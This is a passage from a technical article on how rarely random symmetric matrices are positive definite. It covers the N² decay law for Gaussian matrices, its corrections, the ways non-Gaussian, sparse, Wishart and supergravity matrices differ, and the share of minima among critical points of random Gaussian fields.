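| 5 | 0.635 | 10^−2759 |

The probability falls slowly as the wall first moves in from the edge, because θ ≈ y³/(6√2) when the distance from the edge, y = z + √2, is small. The exponent N²y³/(6√2) is of order 1 when y is of order N^(−2/3), which is also the size of the lowest eigenvalue's ordinary fluctuations in these units. Craig Tracy and Harold Widom had already found the distribution of those fluctuations without using a wall, and Dean and Majumdar show that the cubic law reproduces its tail exactly, which is a strong check. For a wall far above zero, θ approaches z²/2, the value for lifting the whole spectrum by z√N through the average diagonal entry.

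### Numerical tests

Aazami and Easther estimated a coefficient of 1/4, but their simulations, which went up to seven dimensions, gave a larger one. Fitting exp(−aN^α) with α free, they found α ≈ 2.004 and a ≈ 0.329. Dean and Majumdar put little weight on this fit because corrections of order N are significant at such sizes. The exact values support this view, since −ln P_N divided by N² is 0.3315 at N = 7, about a fifth above its limit of 0.2747.

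To reach larger matrices, Dean and Majumdar used two numerical methods. The first improves on plain counting. A positive definite matrix has only positive diagonal entries, so they drew GOE matrices, replaced each diagonal entry by its absolute value, and multiplied the fraction that were then positive definite by 2^−N. This makes positive definite samples 2^N times more frequent, but the method still gives no useful results beyond N = 8.

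Their second method does not generate any matrices. If the λ_i are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, the exponential factor in the joint density is already part of the sampling, and only the product of differences G = ∏ |λ_i − λ_j| remains to be averaged. This gives

P_N = 2^−N ⟨G⟩₊ / ⟨G⟩,

where ⟨G⟩ is the average over unrestricted Gaussian numbers and ⟨G⟩₊ is the average over their absolute values. The formula corrects the coin-flip probability by one ratio, which measures how much the differences shrink when all the numbers are positive. For N = 2, G is the distance between two numbers, its average falls from 1.13 to 0.66, and the ratio is 2 − √2. A quarter of this is the exact value of P_2.

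With 500 million samples for the larger sizes, this method gave the fit already mentioned, −0.272N² − 0.493N + 0.244, for N = 3 to 35. The predicted leading coefficient is −0.2747. An earlier run of the same method, up to about N = 30, gave −0.2755. Dean and Majumdar estimate that the 2008 coefficient is accurate only to about 10%, because the samples fluctuate strongly for large N and the fit leaves out a possible log N term.

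They also tested the predicted shape of the spectrum by directly sampling positive definite matrices of six and seven dimensions and plotting a histogram of their eigenvalues. Even at these sizes, the histogram follows f(x) closely, including the pile-up at zero. It differs mainly at the upper end, where f stops abruptly but the eigenvalue distribution of a finite matrix has a tail.

### The correction of order N

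The leading term overestimates P_N in low dimensions, and almost all of the error comes from leaving out the terms of order N in the exponent. These terms can be evaluated quickly, but Dean and Majumdar only wrote them down, since they wanted just the leading behaviour.

Two effects contribute. The first is the entropy, −N ∫ ρ ln ρ. The second corrects the energy. The double integral in 𝓔 spreads each charge out smoothly, and so includes a repulsion between the charge and itself. Following Dyson, one removes this by cutting the integral off at the typical distance between neighbours, which is proportional to 1/ρ. The correction adds +½N ∫ ρ ln ρ to the exponent and so cancels half of the entropy. What is left is

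−(N/2) ∫ ρ ln ρ.

The order-N term in ln P_N is this expression for the density behind the wall minus the same expression for the semicircle.

For the semicircle, ∫ ρ ln ρ = ½ − ln(π√2) ≈ −0.991. For the constrained density, put x = L sin²φ once more. The logarithm of f splits into

ln(L/2π) + ln cot φ + ln(2 − cos 2φ),

and the averages of the last two parts over the density are 2/3 and ln(1 + √3/2) − 1/6. The sum is ½ + ln(L(2 + √3)/(4π)) ≈ −0.224. Subtracting the semicircle's value leaves ln(1 + 2/√3) ≈ 0.768, so the correction is

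−½ ln(1 + 2/√3) N ≈ −0.384N.

The negative sign reflects crowding, since the wall leaves the charges less room and there are fewer ways to arrange them.

Borot, Eynard and colleagues (2010), in *Large deviations of the maximal eigenvalue of random matrices*, reached the same coefficient by a different route. The value of an integral does not change when one relabels its variables, and this produces exact identities between averages over the eigenvalues, which physicists call loop equations. Borot and colleagues solved them order by order in 1/N for a general potential and a general strength of repulsion. For the GOE with a wall at zero, their formulas combine to

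ln P_N ≈ −(ln 3/4)N² − ½ ln(1 + 2/√3)N − (1/24) ln N − 0.017.

The exact probabilities that Bhargava and colleagues computed allow a direct test. Each entry below is an approximation divided by the exact P_N.

| N | Leading term only | With the order-N term | All four terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.06 | 1.009 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 1.08 | 1.004 |
| 6 | 11 | 1.10 | 1.003 |
| 7 | 16 | 1.11 | 1.002 |

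With all four terms, the error is below 1% even at N = 2 and shrinks roughly as 1/N. This is better evidence for the constant than the simulations by Borot and colleagues, which used N = 30 and strengths of repulsion other than the GOE's. Those simulations agreed very well with the terms of order N² and N, but less convincingly with the constant.

The expansion also explains the coefficients of Dean and Majumdar's fit. The fitted order-N coefficient is −0.493, compared with −0.384 in the expansion, and the fitted N² coefficient is slightly too small in magnitude. These two errors nearly cancel between N = 3 and N = 35, so the fit stays within a factor of about 2 of the four-term formula while the probability falls by 150 orders of magnitude. A fit can therefore be good over this range even if individual coefficients are wrong by a quarter or more.

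For ten dimensions the formula gives P_10 ≈ 2.3 × 10^−14, about 40 billion times smaller than the coin-flip estimate. For a hundred dimensions it gives P_100 ≈ 3 × 10^−1210, while the coin-flip estimate is 8 × 10^−31. The leading term, 3^(−N²/4), is too large by 17 orders of magnitude for N = 100, even though its exponent is right to within 1.4%.

### Which parts are theorems

Dean and Majumdar's argument is a physicist's derivation. It replaces N points by a smooth density, and it takes an integral over all densities to be equal to its largest contribution. Gérard Ben Arous and Alice Guionnet had already supplied most of the rigorous support in 1997. In the form that Cunden and colleagues give, their theorem covers any potential that grows fast enough to hold the charges together, and for the GOE it makes the probability of finding the eigenvalues near a density ρ about

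exp(−N²(𝓔[ρ] − 𝓔_free)).

Dedieu and Malajovich used this large deviation principle to prove their upper bound, which gives an exponent of order N² but not its constant. Mathematicians still use it this way. For example, a lemma in *On Smale's 17th problem over the reals* (2024) shows that the probability of markedly fewer eigenvalues lying below a given level than the semicircle predicts is at most a multiple of e^(−N²/C), for some constant C.

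The theorem gives an upper bound with the right constant. The densities with no charge below zero form a closed set, and the smallest excess energy in that set is (ln 3)/4, so P_N decays at least as fast as 3^(−N²/4), to leading order in the exponent. The theorem alone does not give the lower bound, because any density on the positive half-line has neighbours with a tiny amount of charge below zero, and the theorem does not distinguish between them. Instead, one can bound P_N from below by the probability that each eigenvalue lies in a very small interval around the positive position that the density f assigns to it. If the widths of these intervals are some fixed power of 1/N, this restriction changes the estimate by a factor of about e^(−cN ln N), which is negligible beside e^(−N²).

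We still have to confirm that f has the lowest energy. Potential theory, the mathematics of charge distributions, guarantees that exactly one density minimises the energy, and that it is the one satisfying both the equation for C and a matching inequality outside the occupied interval. The lecture notes *An introduction to random matrix theory* (2017) therefore describe the step from Dean and Majumdar's equation to a complete proof as presenting no difficulty.

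The corrections took longer to justify. Borot and colleagues assumed that ln P_N has an expansion in powers of 1/N, apart from the logarithm, and said that a proof was in progress. Borot and Guionnet later provided one under certain technical conditions. Deaño and Simm (2016), in *On the probability of positive-definiteness in the gGUE via semi-classical Laguerre polynomials*, gave a separate proof for the Gaussian unitary ensemble, whose matrices have complex entries. The repulsion factor in that ensemble is the square of the GOE's, so the leading exponent doubles to −(ln 3/2)N². Their theorem has no term of order N, as the Coulomb gas argument predicts, because doubling the repulsion also doubles the self-repulsion correction, which then cancels all of the entropy instead of half.

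## What changes if a few eigenvalues may be negative, or the matrix is not a standard Gaussian one?

The N² law applies to the probability that all N eigenvalues are positive when the matrix entries are independent Gaussians with mean zero. If some eigenvalues may be negative, the exponent is still of order N² unless the share allowed to be negative is close to one half. Changing the type of matrix can have a larger effect, and for some types every eigenvalue is certain to be positive.

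### Allowing some negative eigenvalues

Dean and Majumdar's wall kept every charge to the right of zero. Majumdar, Nadal and colleagues (2009), in *The Index Distribution of Gaussian Random Matrices*, instead put cN charges on the right and the rest on the left, and again looked for the arrangement with the lowest energy. The probability that a fraction c of the eigenvalues of a GOE matrix is positive is then about

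exp(−N²Φ(c)).

The function Φ is symmetric about c = 1/2, where it is zero, and rises to (ln 3)/4 at c = 1.

For c strictly between 1/2 and 1, the charges form two groups with a gap between them. In Majumdar, Nadal and colleagues (2010), in *How many eigenvalues of a Gaussian random matrix are positive?*, the density in units of √N is

f(x) = (1/π) √[(L − x)(x + L/a)(x + L − L/a) / x], with L = a√2/√(a² − a + 1).

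The parameter a runs from 1, which gives the semicircle, to 2, which gives the density behind the wall. Positive eigenvalues lie between 0 and L and pile up at zero, while negative ones lie between −L/a and −(L − L/a). For example, if 10 of 100 eigenvalues are negative, they typically lie between about −11.3 and −4.6, leaving −4.6 to 0 empty. A GOE matrix with few negative eigenvalues is therefore not close to positive definite, because the many eigenvalues just above zero push the negative ones well below it.

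To check the density, Majumdar and colleagues diagonalised a million 20 × 20 matrices and kept those with exactly 12 positive eigenvalues. To estimate Φ, they simulated 50 charges while keeping the number on the right from falling below a chosen level, then joined the results for successive levels. The simulated Φ agrees well with the formula near c = 1/2 and less well far from it, where corrections for finite N are larger.

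The table gives the leading estimate for N = 100 beside the coin-flip probability of exactly the same count.

| Positive eigenvalues out of 100 | Φ(c) | GOE, leading term | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.0075 | 10^−33 | 1 × 10^−2 |
| 70 | 0.034 | 10^−150 | 2 × 10^−5 |
| 80 | 0.085 | 10^−370 | 4 × 10^−10 |
| 90 | 0.163 | 10^−710 | 1 × 10^−17 |
| 100 | 0.275 | 10^−1193 | 8 × 10^−31 |

Even a 60–40 split, which is unremarkable for coins, is rarer for the GOE than 100 heads in a row.

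The slope of Φ near c = 1 shows how much allowing one negative eigenvalue raises the probability. The positive eigenvalues push the negative one to the left until the spring balances them at −L/2, or about −0.82√N. Moving there from the wall lowers the energy by N ln(2 + √3), so one negative eigenvalue is more likely than none by a factor that grows like (2 + √3)^N ≈ 3.73^N. The exact factor for small matrices already grows at about this rate, from 19 for N = 3 to about 270 for N = 5, or 3.75 times per dimension. At N = 100 the factor is about 10^57, whereas for coin flips it is only 100.

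In the middle of the distribution, Φ(c) is approximately

(π²/2)(c − ½)² / ln(1/|c − ½|).

If the number of positive eigenvalues differs from N/2 by a small n, then c − ½ = n/N and the logarithm is close to ln N. The probability is then about exp(−π²n²/(2 ln N)), a bell curve with variance (ln N)/π². Cavagna, Garrahan and Giardina argued for this curve in 2000. Majumdar and colleagues later confirmed the variance but pointed out that the curve is not strictly Gaussian, because the logarithm depends slightly on n.

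For N = 1000, the formula (ln N)/π² gives a variance of 0.70 for the number of positive eigenvalues. The formula omits a constant of about 0.24, estimated from the exact probabilities for N = 3 and N = 5, so the variance is about 0.94. Roughly 99% of GOE matrices of this size have between 498 and 502 positive eigenvalues. If the signs were independent coin flips, the variance would be N/4 = 250, and the count would often differ from 500 by 15 or more. GOE eigenvalues repel each other, which keeps their spacing almost regular, so the number above zero varies little.

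### Adding a multiple of the identity

Adding ½s|x|² to a function adds sI to its Hessian, which raises every eigenvalue by s. So J + sI has only positive eigenvalues if every eigenvalue of J is above −s. The probability of this is exp(−θ(−s/√N)N²), where θ(z) is the coefficient that the Coulomb gas calculation gives for a wall at z.

The exponential suppression of the probability falls to zero as s approaches √(2N), the half-width of the semicircle. For N = 100, where √(2N) is 14.1, the probability reaches 2^−100, the value for independent coin flips, at a shift of about 10.2. It then rises sharply, from roughly 3% at a shift of 13 to more than 99% at 15, because the lowest eigenvalue of J fluctuates by less than half a unit.

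When the shift is beyond the edge, the rare event is a negative eigenvalue, and moving a single charge is enough to produce one. The net force pulling back a charge at x√N, beyond the edge, is √N·√(x² − 2), so the work needed to move it there is of order N. With a shift of 17 at N = 100, the chance of any negative eigenvalue is of order 10^−8. *Large deviations of the spectral radius of iid subgaussian random matrices* (Han, 2026) proves a similar contrast for matrices with no symmetry, whose eigenvalues fill a disc in the complex plane. The probability that one eigenvalue lies far outside the disc is of order e^(−cN), while the probability that all of them lie in a smaller disc is at most e^(−cN²) if the entries have a bounded density.

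Whether the N² law applies therefore depends on the size of the shift relative to N^(1/2). A fixed shift, such as s = 1 for every N, becomes negligible as N grows.

### Entries that are not Gaussian

The semicircle law holds for independent entries of almost any distribution, provided that they have the right variances. P_N depends much more on the distribution, as a matrix of random signs shows. Let the diagonal entries be 1 or −1 and the off-diagonal entries 1/√2 or −1/√2, all decided by fair coin tosses, so that the variances match the GOE's. A positive definite matrix must have 1 everywhere on its diagonal. For any three axes i, j and k, the determinant of the corresponding 3 × 3 block is then

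−½ ± 1/√2,

with the plus sign if the product J_ij J_jk J_ik is positive. Every such product therefore has to be positive. The signs in the first row can be chosen freely, and they fix all the others, so only 2^(N−1) of the 2^(N(N−1)/2) off-diagonal patterns remain. All of them do give positive definite matrices, so the probability is exactly

2^(−(N² − N + 2)/2).

The exponent is again of order N², but its leading coefficient is (ln 2)/2 ≈ 0.347, compared with 0.275 for the GOE. At N = 100 the probability is about 10^−1490. The positive definite matrices are also quite different from those in the GOE, since 99 of their eigenvalues equal 0.29 and the last is 71.

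For bounded entries in general, Bordenave and Caputo (2012), in *A large deviation principle for Wigner matrices without Gaussian tails*, recall that the probability of a departure from the semicircle is at most e^(−cN²) for some c > 0. Han notes that such bounds extend to entries with tails as light as a Gaussian's but do not determine the exact rate. The N² in the exponent thus holds for light-tailed entries with no common shift, but the constant (ln 3)/4 is the value for the GOE.

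Universality for the largest eigenvalue does not imply universality for positivity. *An RDT based approach to large deviations of Wishart and Wigner matrices* (2026) cites a theorem that unusually large top eigenvalues are as rare as in the Gaussian case if the entries are "sharp sub-Gaussian", a condition that random signs satisfy. That theorem concerns one eigenvalue moving outward. Positivity involves all the eigenvalues, and its probability for random sign matrices still differs from that for the GOE.

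Heavier tails change the power of N itself. Suppose that a large value x has a probability of order e^(−|x|^α) with α below 2. As in the lower bound for the GOE, one way to make the matrix positive definite is to raise every diagonal entry just above √(2N). Each raised entry has a probability of about exp(−(2N)^(α/2)), and there are N of them, so

P ≥ exp(−cN^(1+α/2))

for some constant c. For Gaussian entries the bound was e^(−N²), and heavier tails give a smaller power of N.

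Take the two-sided exponential distribution (α = 1), scaled to the GOE's variances. A diagonal entry exceeds √(2N) with probability ½e^(−2√N), which gives

P ≥ about 2^−N exp(−2N^(3/2)).

At N = 100 this is 10^−899, compared with 10^−1210 for the GOE. At N = 1000 the probabilities are about e^(−64,000) and e^(−275,000).

Bordenave and Caputo prove that no other construction does substantially better than this one. For tails of this type, any fixed change in the shape of the spectrum has a probability of order exp(−cN^(1+α/2)), so the power 1 + α/2 is exact. In their picture, the few entries as large as √N form a sparse network and the rest of the matrix contributes an ordinary semicircle, so the large entries can only produce spectra that combine a semicircle with some other distribution.

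The chance that every eigenvalue is positive depends on the upper tail of the diagonal entries, because the average eigenvalue equals the average diagonal entry and large off-diagonal entries cannot raise it. For α between 1 and 2, a theorem of Bordenave and Caputo implies that if the diagonal entries have a heavy tail only on the negative side, P falls faster than exp(−CN^(1+α/2)) for every C, however heavy the off-diagonal tails are.

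Power-law tails slow the decay further. If a diagonal entry exceeds x with probability of order x^(−γ), and γ is above 4 so that the lowest eigenvalue of the off-diagonal part stays near −√(2N), then the diagonal entries are all large enough to make every eigenvalue positive with probability about exp(−(γ/2)N ln N). This decays only slightly faster than exponentially in N.

### Weak and sparse coupling

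The N² law also assumes that every pair of variables interacts at full strength. *A Global View on The Search for de-Sitter Vacua* (2011), a string theory paper, considers random Hessians with suppressed off-diagonal entries. It estimates the probability that every eigenvalue is positive as the product of e^(−cN) and e^(−bN²), and the second factor dominates when N exceeds c/b.

Raising the diagonal gives an upper bound on b, the coefficient of N². If the off-diagonal entries of a GOE matrix are multiplied by a factor y below 1, the lowest eigenvalue of the off-diagonal part is about −y√(2N). The matrix is then positive definite if every diagonal entry exceeds y√(2N), which has a probability of about exp(−y²N²) when N is large, so b is at most y². For y = 0.1 and N = 100, each diagonal entry has to exceed 1.41, which has a probability of 7.9%. The matrix is therefore positive definite with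 a probability of at least about 10^−110, a thousand orders of magnitude above the GOE value. At N = 10 the off-diagonal part hardly matters, and the probability is close to 2^−10, as if the sign of each eigenvalue were an independent coin flip.

Coupling can also be sparse, with each off-diagonal entry nonzero only with probability p. All of them vanish with probability (1 − p)^(N(N−1)/2), and the eigenvalues of the resulting diagonal matrix are all positive with probability 2^−N. For N = 1000 and p = 0.05, the probability that every eigenvalue is positive is therefore at least about e^(−26,300), compared with about e^(−275,000) for the GOE. Han describes a 2025 theorem by Augeri in which the probability of changes to the spectrum of such matrices is exponentially small, with an exponent of order N²p. This matches the lower bound in order of magnitude when Np is much larger than ln N. A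 Hessian whose variables each interact with a fixed number of others lies outside that range.

### Matrices that are never negative

A Wishart matrix has the form W = AAᵀ, where A is an N × Q matrix of independent Gaussian entries. Statisticians meet it as a sample covariance matrix, with Q observations of N quantities (up to a factor of 1/Q). For any vector v,

vᵀWv = |Aᵀv|²,

which is never negative. If Q is at least N, all the eigenvalues are positive with probability 1. If Q is smaller, N − Q of them are exactly zero and the others are positive.

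Eigenvalue repulsion is as strong here as in the GOE, because the joint density of the eigenvalues contains the same product of differences. But the density is zero whenever any eigenvalue is negative, which Marsh, McAllister and Wrase (2011) describe in *The Wasteland of Random Supergravities* as a hard wall at zero. Repulsion makes positivity rare only if the typical spectrum extends below zero.

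Subtracting a small multiple of the identity brings the N² law back. Take the complex version of the Wishart ensemble with Q = N, scaled so that its spectrum runs from 0 to 4. Its joint density is proportional to

exp(−N Σ x_i) ∏ (x_i − x_j)²

for positive x_i. Raising all N eigenvalues by s leaves the differences unchanged and multiplies the density by e^(−N²s). The probability that every eigenvalue exceeds s is therefore exactly e^(−N²s). At N = 100, W − 0.01I has only positive eigenvalues with probability e^(−100), although W itself is positive with certainty and its average eigenvalue is 1.

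### Sums of matrices in supergravity

Physicists have applied these ideas most fully to supergravity, a theory of gravity with supersymmetry, a symmetry between types of particle. String theory leads to supergravity at low energies, with N complex fields whose energy depends on two functions, the superpotential and the Kähler potential. As in the string landscapes of the first section, a minimum of the energy is a possible vacuum.

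Marsh and colleagues treated the derivatives of the two functions as independent random numbers and worked out the Hessian at a critical point. This 2N × 2N matrix is approximately the sum of a GOE-like (Wigner) matrix, two Wishart matrices and a multiple of the identity. The Wishart matrices only raise the eigenvalues, while the Wigner matrix lowers some of them. For N = 200, the calculated spectrum of this sum matches simulations of the full Hessian with no adjustable parameters, and a significant fraction of the eigenvalues are negative.

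They then drew random Hessians, counted the positive definite ones for N up to about 23, and fitted P ∝ exp(−cN^p). The full Hessian gave p = 1.50 ± 0.10, and the sum of three independent matrices gave 1.90 ± 0.04. They differ partly because the Wigner part of the full Hessian shares random numbers with one of the Wishart parts. Marsh and colleagues still think p is about 2 for large N, because most of the sizes they could simulate are too small for the large-N theory to apply.

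The exact GOE values support their caution about these fits. Between N = 2 and N = 8, −ln P_N grows roughly as N^1.7, although the true exponent is 2. Doubling every probability, to count all-negative matrices as well, raises the fitted exponent to 2.0. A constant factor can thus change the fitted exponent by 0.3, so a value of 1.5 from this range is weak evidence against the N² law.

They also argue for universality, meaning that the distribution of the random numbers does not matter if its higher moments are suitably bounded. That is right for the spectrum, but the sign matrices and the exponential tails show that the distribution can change the constant, or even the power of N, in the probability that every eigenvalue is positive.

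Near-supersymmetric critical points are more often stable. When supersymmetry is only weakly broken, it makes all but two of the eigenvalues large and positive. Denef and Douglas had concluded that adjusting one entry was enough to make the last two positive, but Marsh and colleagues found a correction that this analysis left out. If a direction with small curvature h is coupled with strength v to one with large curvature λ, the lower eigenvalue is about h − v²/λ. Each of the N − 1 heavy directions lowers the light eigenvalues in this way, so the total reduction grows with N. Simulations gave p = 1.28 ± 0.03 and c = 0.083 ± 0.008. Positivity is still rare, but much less so, and the review *Inflation and String Theory* (2014) concludes that most metastable vacua arise in regions of approximate supersymmetry.

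*The Scale of Inflation in the Landscape* (2013) applies the relaxed condition from the start of this section to the same models. Small-field inflation, a possible phase of rapid expansion in the early universe, does not require every eigenvalue to be positive. The paper finds exponentially more critical points suitable for this kind of inflation than true minima.

Bachlechner (2014), in *On Gaussian Random Supergravity*, treated the superpotential as a Gaussian random field, which correlates its derivatives, and found a slower decay, with ln P proportional to −N. The Wigner part of the Hessian is proportional to F, the vector of N numbers that measures how strongly supersymmetry is broken, so the whole negative part of the spectrum shrinks when F is short. A short F requires unusual values of only N numbers, whereas moving the eigenvalues against one another involves about N². Models with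 independent entries of fixed size leave out this possibility. The estimate relies on rough approximations and the simplest Kähler potential, so it does not settle what happens in string theory.

### What to check before using the N² law

The first step is to find where the typical spectrum lies relative to zero. One matrix of the relevant size is usually enough, because the number of negative eigenvalues of a GOE-like matrix varies little between draws. If the lowest eigenvalue is clearly above zero, the N² law does not apply. If the matrix is a shifted GOE matrix and only a thin edge of its spectrum is negative, θ(z) gives a better estimate than (ln 3)/4.

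The shape of the spectrum does not determine P, the probability that every eigenvalue is positive. At N = 100, matrices with Gaussian, random-sign and exponential entries all have nearly the same semicircular spectrum, but ln P is about −2,785 for Gaussian entries, −3,430 for random signs and at least −2,070 for exponential entries. To choose between such values, a modeller has to know the distribution of the diagonal entries out to about √(2N), which is 14 standard deviations at N = 100. Data rarely extend that far, so modellers usually have to assume the shape of the tail.

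Dependence between the entries matters even more than their tails. The whole spectrum of a GOE matrix is so unlikely to shift because the average diagonal entry has a variance of only 1/N. If the diagonal entries share a common random part, the variance of their average can stay fixed at v as N grows. The average then reaches √(2N) with probability about e^(−N/v), which decays only exponentially in N. The Hessian of a Gaussian random field has such a common part, which depends on the height of the field at the point.

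## Does the N² law hold at the critical points of a random function?

The N² law usually fails at the critical points of a random function. In an isotropic Gaussian random field, whose statistics are the same at every point and in every direction, the fraction of critical points that are minima falls roughly as e^(−N). The diagonal entries of the Hessian share a random part, which can shift all the eigenvalues together. The probability of a shift large enough to make them all positive has an exponent of order N instead of N². The N² law returns when something fixes the shared part. For a few random functions, the function's value at the critical point fixes it.

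### Counting critical points

To find the share of minima, we need the distribution of the Hessian at critical points, which differs from its distribution at points chosen at random. In one dimension, the slope f′ lies within ε of zero on an interval of width about 2ε/|f″| around each critical point. A search for places where the slope is nearly zero therefore finds flat critical points more often than sharply curved ones. Weighting each place by |f″| corrects this, and the number of critical points in an interval is exactly

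∫ δ(f′(x)) |f″(x)| dx,

where the delta function δ picks out the zeros of the slope.

In N dimensions the region where the gradient is nearly zero has a volume proportional to 1/|det H|, where H is the Hessian, so the weight becomes |det H|. The number of critical points with index k is

∫ δ(∇f(x)) |det H(x)| 1[H(x) has index k] dx.

This is the Kac–Rice formula, which *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (2025) describes more generally as a way to count the solutions of N equations.

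Averaging the formula is easy if the field is Gaussian and stationary, meaning that its statistics do not depend on position. The gradient at a point is then independent of the height and the Hessian at the same point, so it contributes the same factor for every index. The share of critical points with index k, as a ratio of average counts, is

E[|det H| · 1(H has index k)] / E|det H|,

where H is now the Hessian at a typical point. The only other thing we need is the distribution of that matrix.

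### The shared part of the Hessian

For a stationary random function f with coordinates x and y, the covariance of the curvatures f_xx and f_yy equals the variance of the mixed derivative f_xy, because both equal the same fourth derivative of f's covariance function. In a GOE matrix, two diagonal entries have covariance 0, while an off-diagonal entry has variance 1/2. The Hessian at a typical point of a stationary random function therefore cannot be a GOE matrix.

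If the field is also isotropic, this identity fixes everything except the overall scale. When the off-diagonal entries have variance 1/2, the diagonal entries have variance 3/2, and any two of them have covariance 1/2. Azaïs and Delmas (2019), in *Mean number and correlation function of critical points of isotropic Gaussian fields*, write such a Hessian as

H = J − ΛI,

where J is a GOE matrix and Λ is an independent Gaussian number with mean zero and variance 1/2. *Expected number density of critical points of smooth Gaussian random fields* (2026) uses the name "Gaussian orthogonally invariant" for this wider family of matrices.

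The covariance identity also explains why saddles and extrema are equally common on average in two dimensions. It makes the average of the determinant f_xx f_yy − f_xy² zero, and without the absolute value the Kac–Rice formula averages this determinant, counting minima and maxima as +1 and saddles as −1. A 2 × 2 GOE matrix has an average determinant of −1/2, so using it as the Hessian would make saddles too common.

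Morse theory, which relates a function's critical points to the shape of its domain, extends this rule to N dimensions. If N_i is the number of critical points of index i, then N₀ − N₁ + N₂ − … depends only on the domain, and it is zero for a periodic box. Easther and colleagues point out that the GOE breaks this rule in even dimensions. For N = 4 its proportions are 1 : 72 : 261 : 72 : 1, and the alternating sum is 119. In odd dimensions, the symmetry between a function and its negative makes the sum zero in both models, so the rule cannot distinguish them.

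### Why minima are only exponentially rare

The matrix J − ΛI has only positive eigenvalues if Λ lies below every eigenvalue of J. The lowest eigenvalue of J is close to −√(2N), and the density of Λ is proportional to e^(−Λ²), so at a typical point this has a probability of about e^(−2N). In the GOE, the same shift has a probability of about e^(−N²). In *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, Bray and Dean (2006) used the Coulomb gas to explain the difference. For a random field, the part of the energy that is of order N² does not depend on the average eigenvalue. Squeezing the spectrum still raises the energy as much as it does in the GOE, so the semicircle shifts without changing shape.

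The determinant then makes minima more common. Its logarithm is Σ ln|λ_i − Λ|, where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of J, and the derivative of this sum with respect to Λ is

Σ 1/(Λ − λ_i).

This is the force that the eigenvalues would exert on an extra charge at Λ. Inside the semicircle it balances the pull of the spring, which is Λ. The logarithm of the determinant therefore grows as Λ²/2, and the determinant is about e^N times larger at the edge of the semicircle than at its centre. Multiplying e^(−2N) by e^N gives

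P(minimum) ≈ e^(−N).

Yamada and Vilenkin (2017), in *Hessian eigenvalue distribution in a random Gaussian landscape*, obtain the same two factors, e^(−2N) for a typical point and e^(−N) for a critical point.

At critical points in general, Λ has a density proportional to e^(−Λ²) · e^(Λ²/2) = e^(−Λ²/2), so its variance is about 1. The index is the number of eigenvalues of J below Λ. Near zero J has about √(2N)/π eigenvalues per unit length, so the index has a standard deviation of about 0.45√N, compared with 0.5√N for coin flips. At N = 50 about 12% of critical points have exactly 25 negative eigenvalues, compared with 11% for coin flips and about half for the GOE. The random field comes close to the coin-flip model, even though the signs of its eigenvalues are far from independent, because one shared random number, Λ, shifts all the eigenvalues together.

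Auffinger and Zeng (2021) later proved the e^(−N) rate in *Complexity of high dimensional Gaussian random fields with isotropic increments*. They computed how fast the average numbers of critical points grow with N. For each fixed index (the number of negative eigenvalues), the exponent per dimension is exactly 1 less than for all critical points together. Their theorem also covers fields in which the differences between points have the same statistics everywhere but the values themselves do not. Because the rate is the same for minima as for saddles of index one or ten, the ratio of these saddles to minima grows more slowly than any exponential. At N = 50, Easther and colleagues' numbers already give 127 saddles of index 1 for every minimum.

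### Exact proportions and the slow approach to e^(−N)

Azaïs and Delmas turn the Kac–Rice average into an exact formula. The joint density of the eigenvalues of J contains the product of their differences, and |det(J − ΛI)| is the product of the differences between Λ and each of them. Together these form the product for N + 1 eigenvalues, one of which is Λ. The density of Λ supplies the Gaussian factor e^(−Λ²/2) that the extra eigenvalue needs, with another factor e^(−Λ²/2) left over. The share of critical points with index k is therefore proportional to

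E[exp(−L²/2)],

where L is the (k + 1)-th lowest eigenvalue of a GOE matrix of size N + 1.

In two dimensions, this gives minima, saddles and maxima in the proportions 1 : 2 : 1 that topology requires. In three dimensions, the share of minima is

(29 − 6√6)/116 ≈ 0.1233,

and the proportions are 1 : 3.05 : 3.05 : 1, against 1 : 19.1 : 19.1 : 1 for the GOE. In four dimensions, they are 1 : 4.17 : 6.35 : 4.17 : 1, and the alternating sum is zero, as Morse theory requires.

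Easther and colleagues had found similar values by numerical integration over the eigenvalues. In four dimensions they got 4.04 saddles of index 1 per minimum, about 3% below the exact ratio. They also tested the theory on actual functions, by adding up random waves in three dimensions and counting the critical points of each index. The proportions were 1 : 3.056 : 3.057 : 1.0008. As the theory predicts, they did not depend on how the strength of the waves varied with wavelength. When the waves came from a cube of wave vectors instead of a sphere, which makes the field anisotropic, the proportions became the coin-flip values 1 : 3 : 3 : 1.

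For up to 100 dimensions they sampled the eigenvalues with a random walk and fitted the share of minima by

ln P = 1.32 − 0.87N,

so that each extra dimension divides the share by about 2.4.

| N | Coin flips | Isotropic Gaussian field | GOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.146 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.123 | 0.0249 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.0599 | 0.00246 |
| 6 | 0.0156 | 0.0135 | 4.6 × 10^−6 |
| 8 | 0.0039 | 0.0029 | 1.0 × 10^−9 |
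| 50 | 9 × 10^−16 | 8 × 10^−19 | 2 × 10^−307 |
| 100 | 8 × 10^−31 | 6 × 10^−38 | 3 × 10^−1210 |

The entry for the field at N = 100 comes from the fit. It is about ten million times smaller than the coin-flip value, and more than a million times larger than e^(−100) ≈ 4 × 10^−44.

The fitted rate of 0.87 per dimension is not the limit. Yamada and Vilenkin extended the calculation to larger N and found that the rate gets close to 1 only at about N = 10,000, so extrapolating from 100 dimensions gives the wrong answer. The exact formula shows why the approach is so slow. For minima, L is the lowest eigenvalue of the larger matrix. It is usually near −√(2N), where exp(−L²/2) is about e^(−N), but the rare matrices whose lowest eigenvalue is higher contribute far more to the average. Raising L by s multiplies exp(−L²/2) by about e^(√(2N)s). By the cubic law for a wall near the edge of the semicircle,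 such a matrix has a probability of about exp(−√N s³/(6√2)). The product is largest at s = 2, which gives

P(minimum) ≈ exp(−N + (4√2/3)√N).

The rate per dimension is then about 1 − 1.89/√N, or 0.81 at N = 100 and 0.98 at N = 10,000. Yamada and Vilenkin's fitting formula gives 0.83 and 0.98.

The Hessian at a minimum of a random field also has a different spectrum from a positive definite GOE matrix. Its spectrum is close to a shifted semicircle, with a slight excess of eigenvalues near the lower edge. Yamada and Vilenkin estimate that its smallest eigenvalue is of order 1/√N in GOE units, or about 0.1 at N = 100, compared with about 0.002 for a positive definite GOE matrix. The determinant contributes to this difference because it gives almost no weight to critical points with an eigenvalue close to zero.

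### Adding a bowl

Physicists often confine a random function by adding a quadratic bowl ½m|x|². The shift m would have to be about √(2N) to make a GOE matrix positive definite, but half of that is enough at the critical points of a random field. The density of Λ there is proportional to

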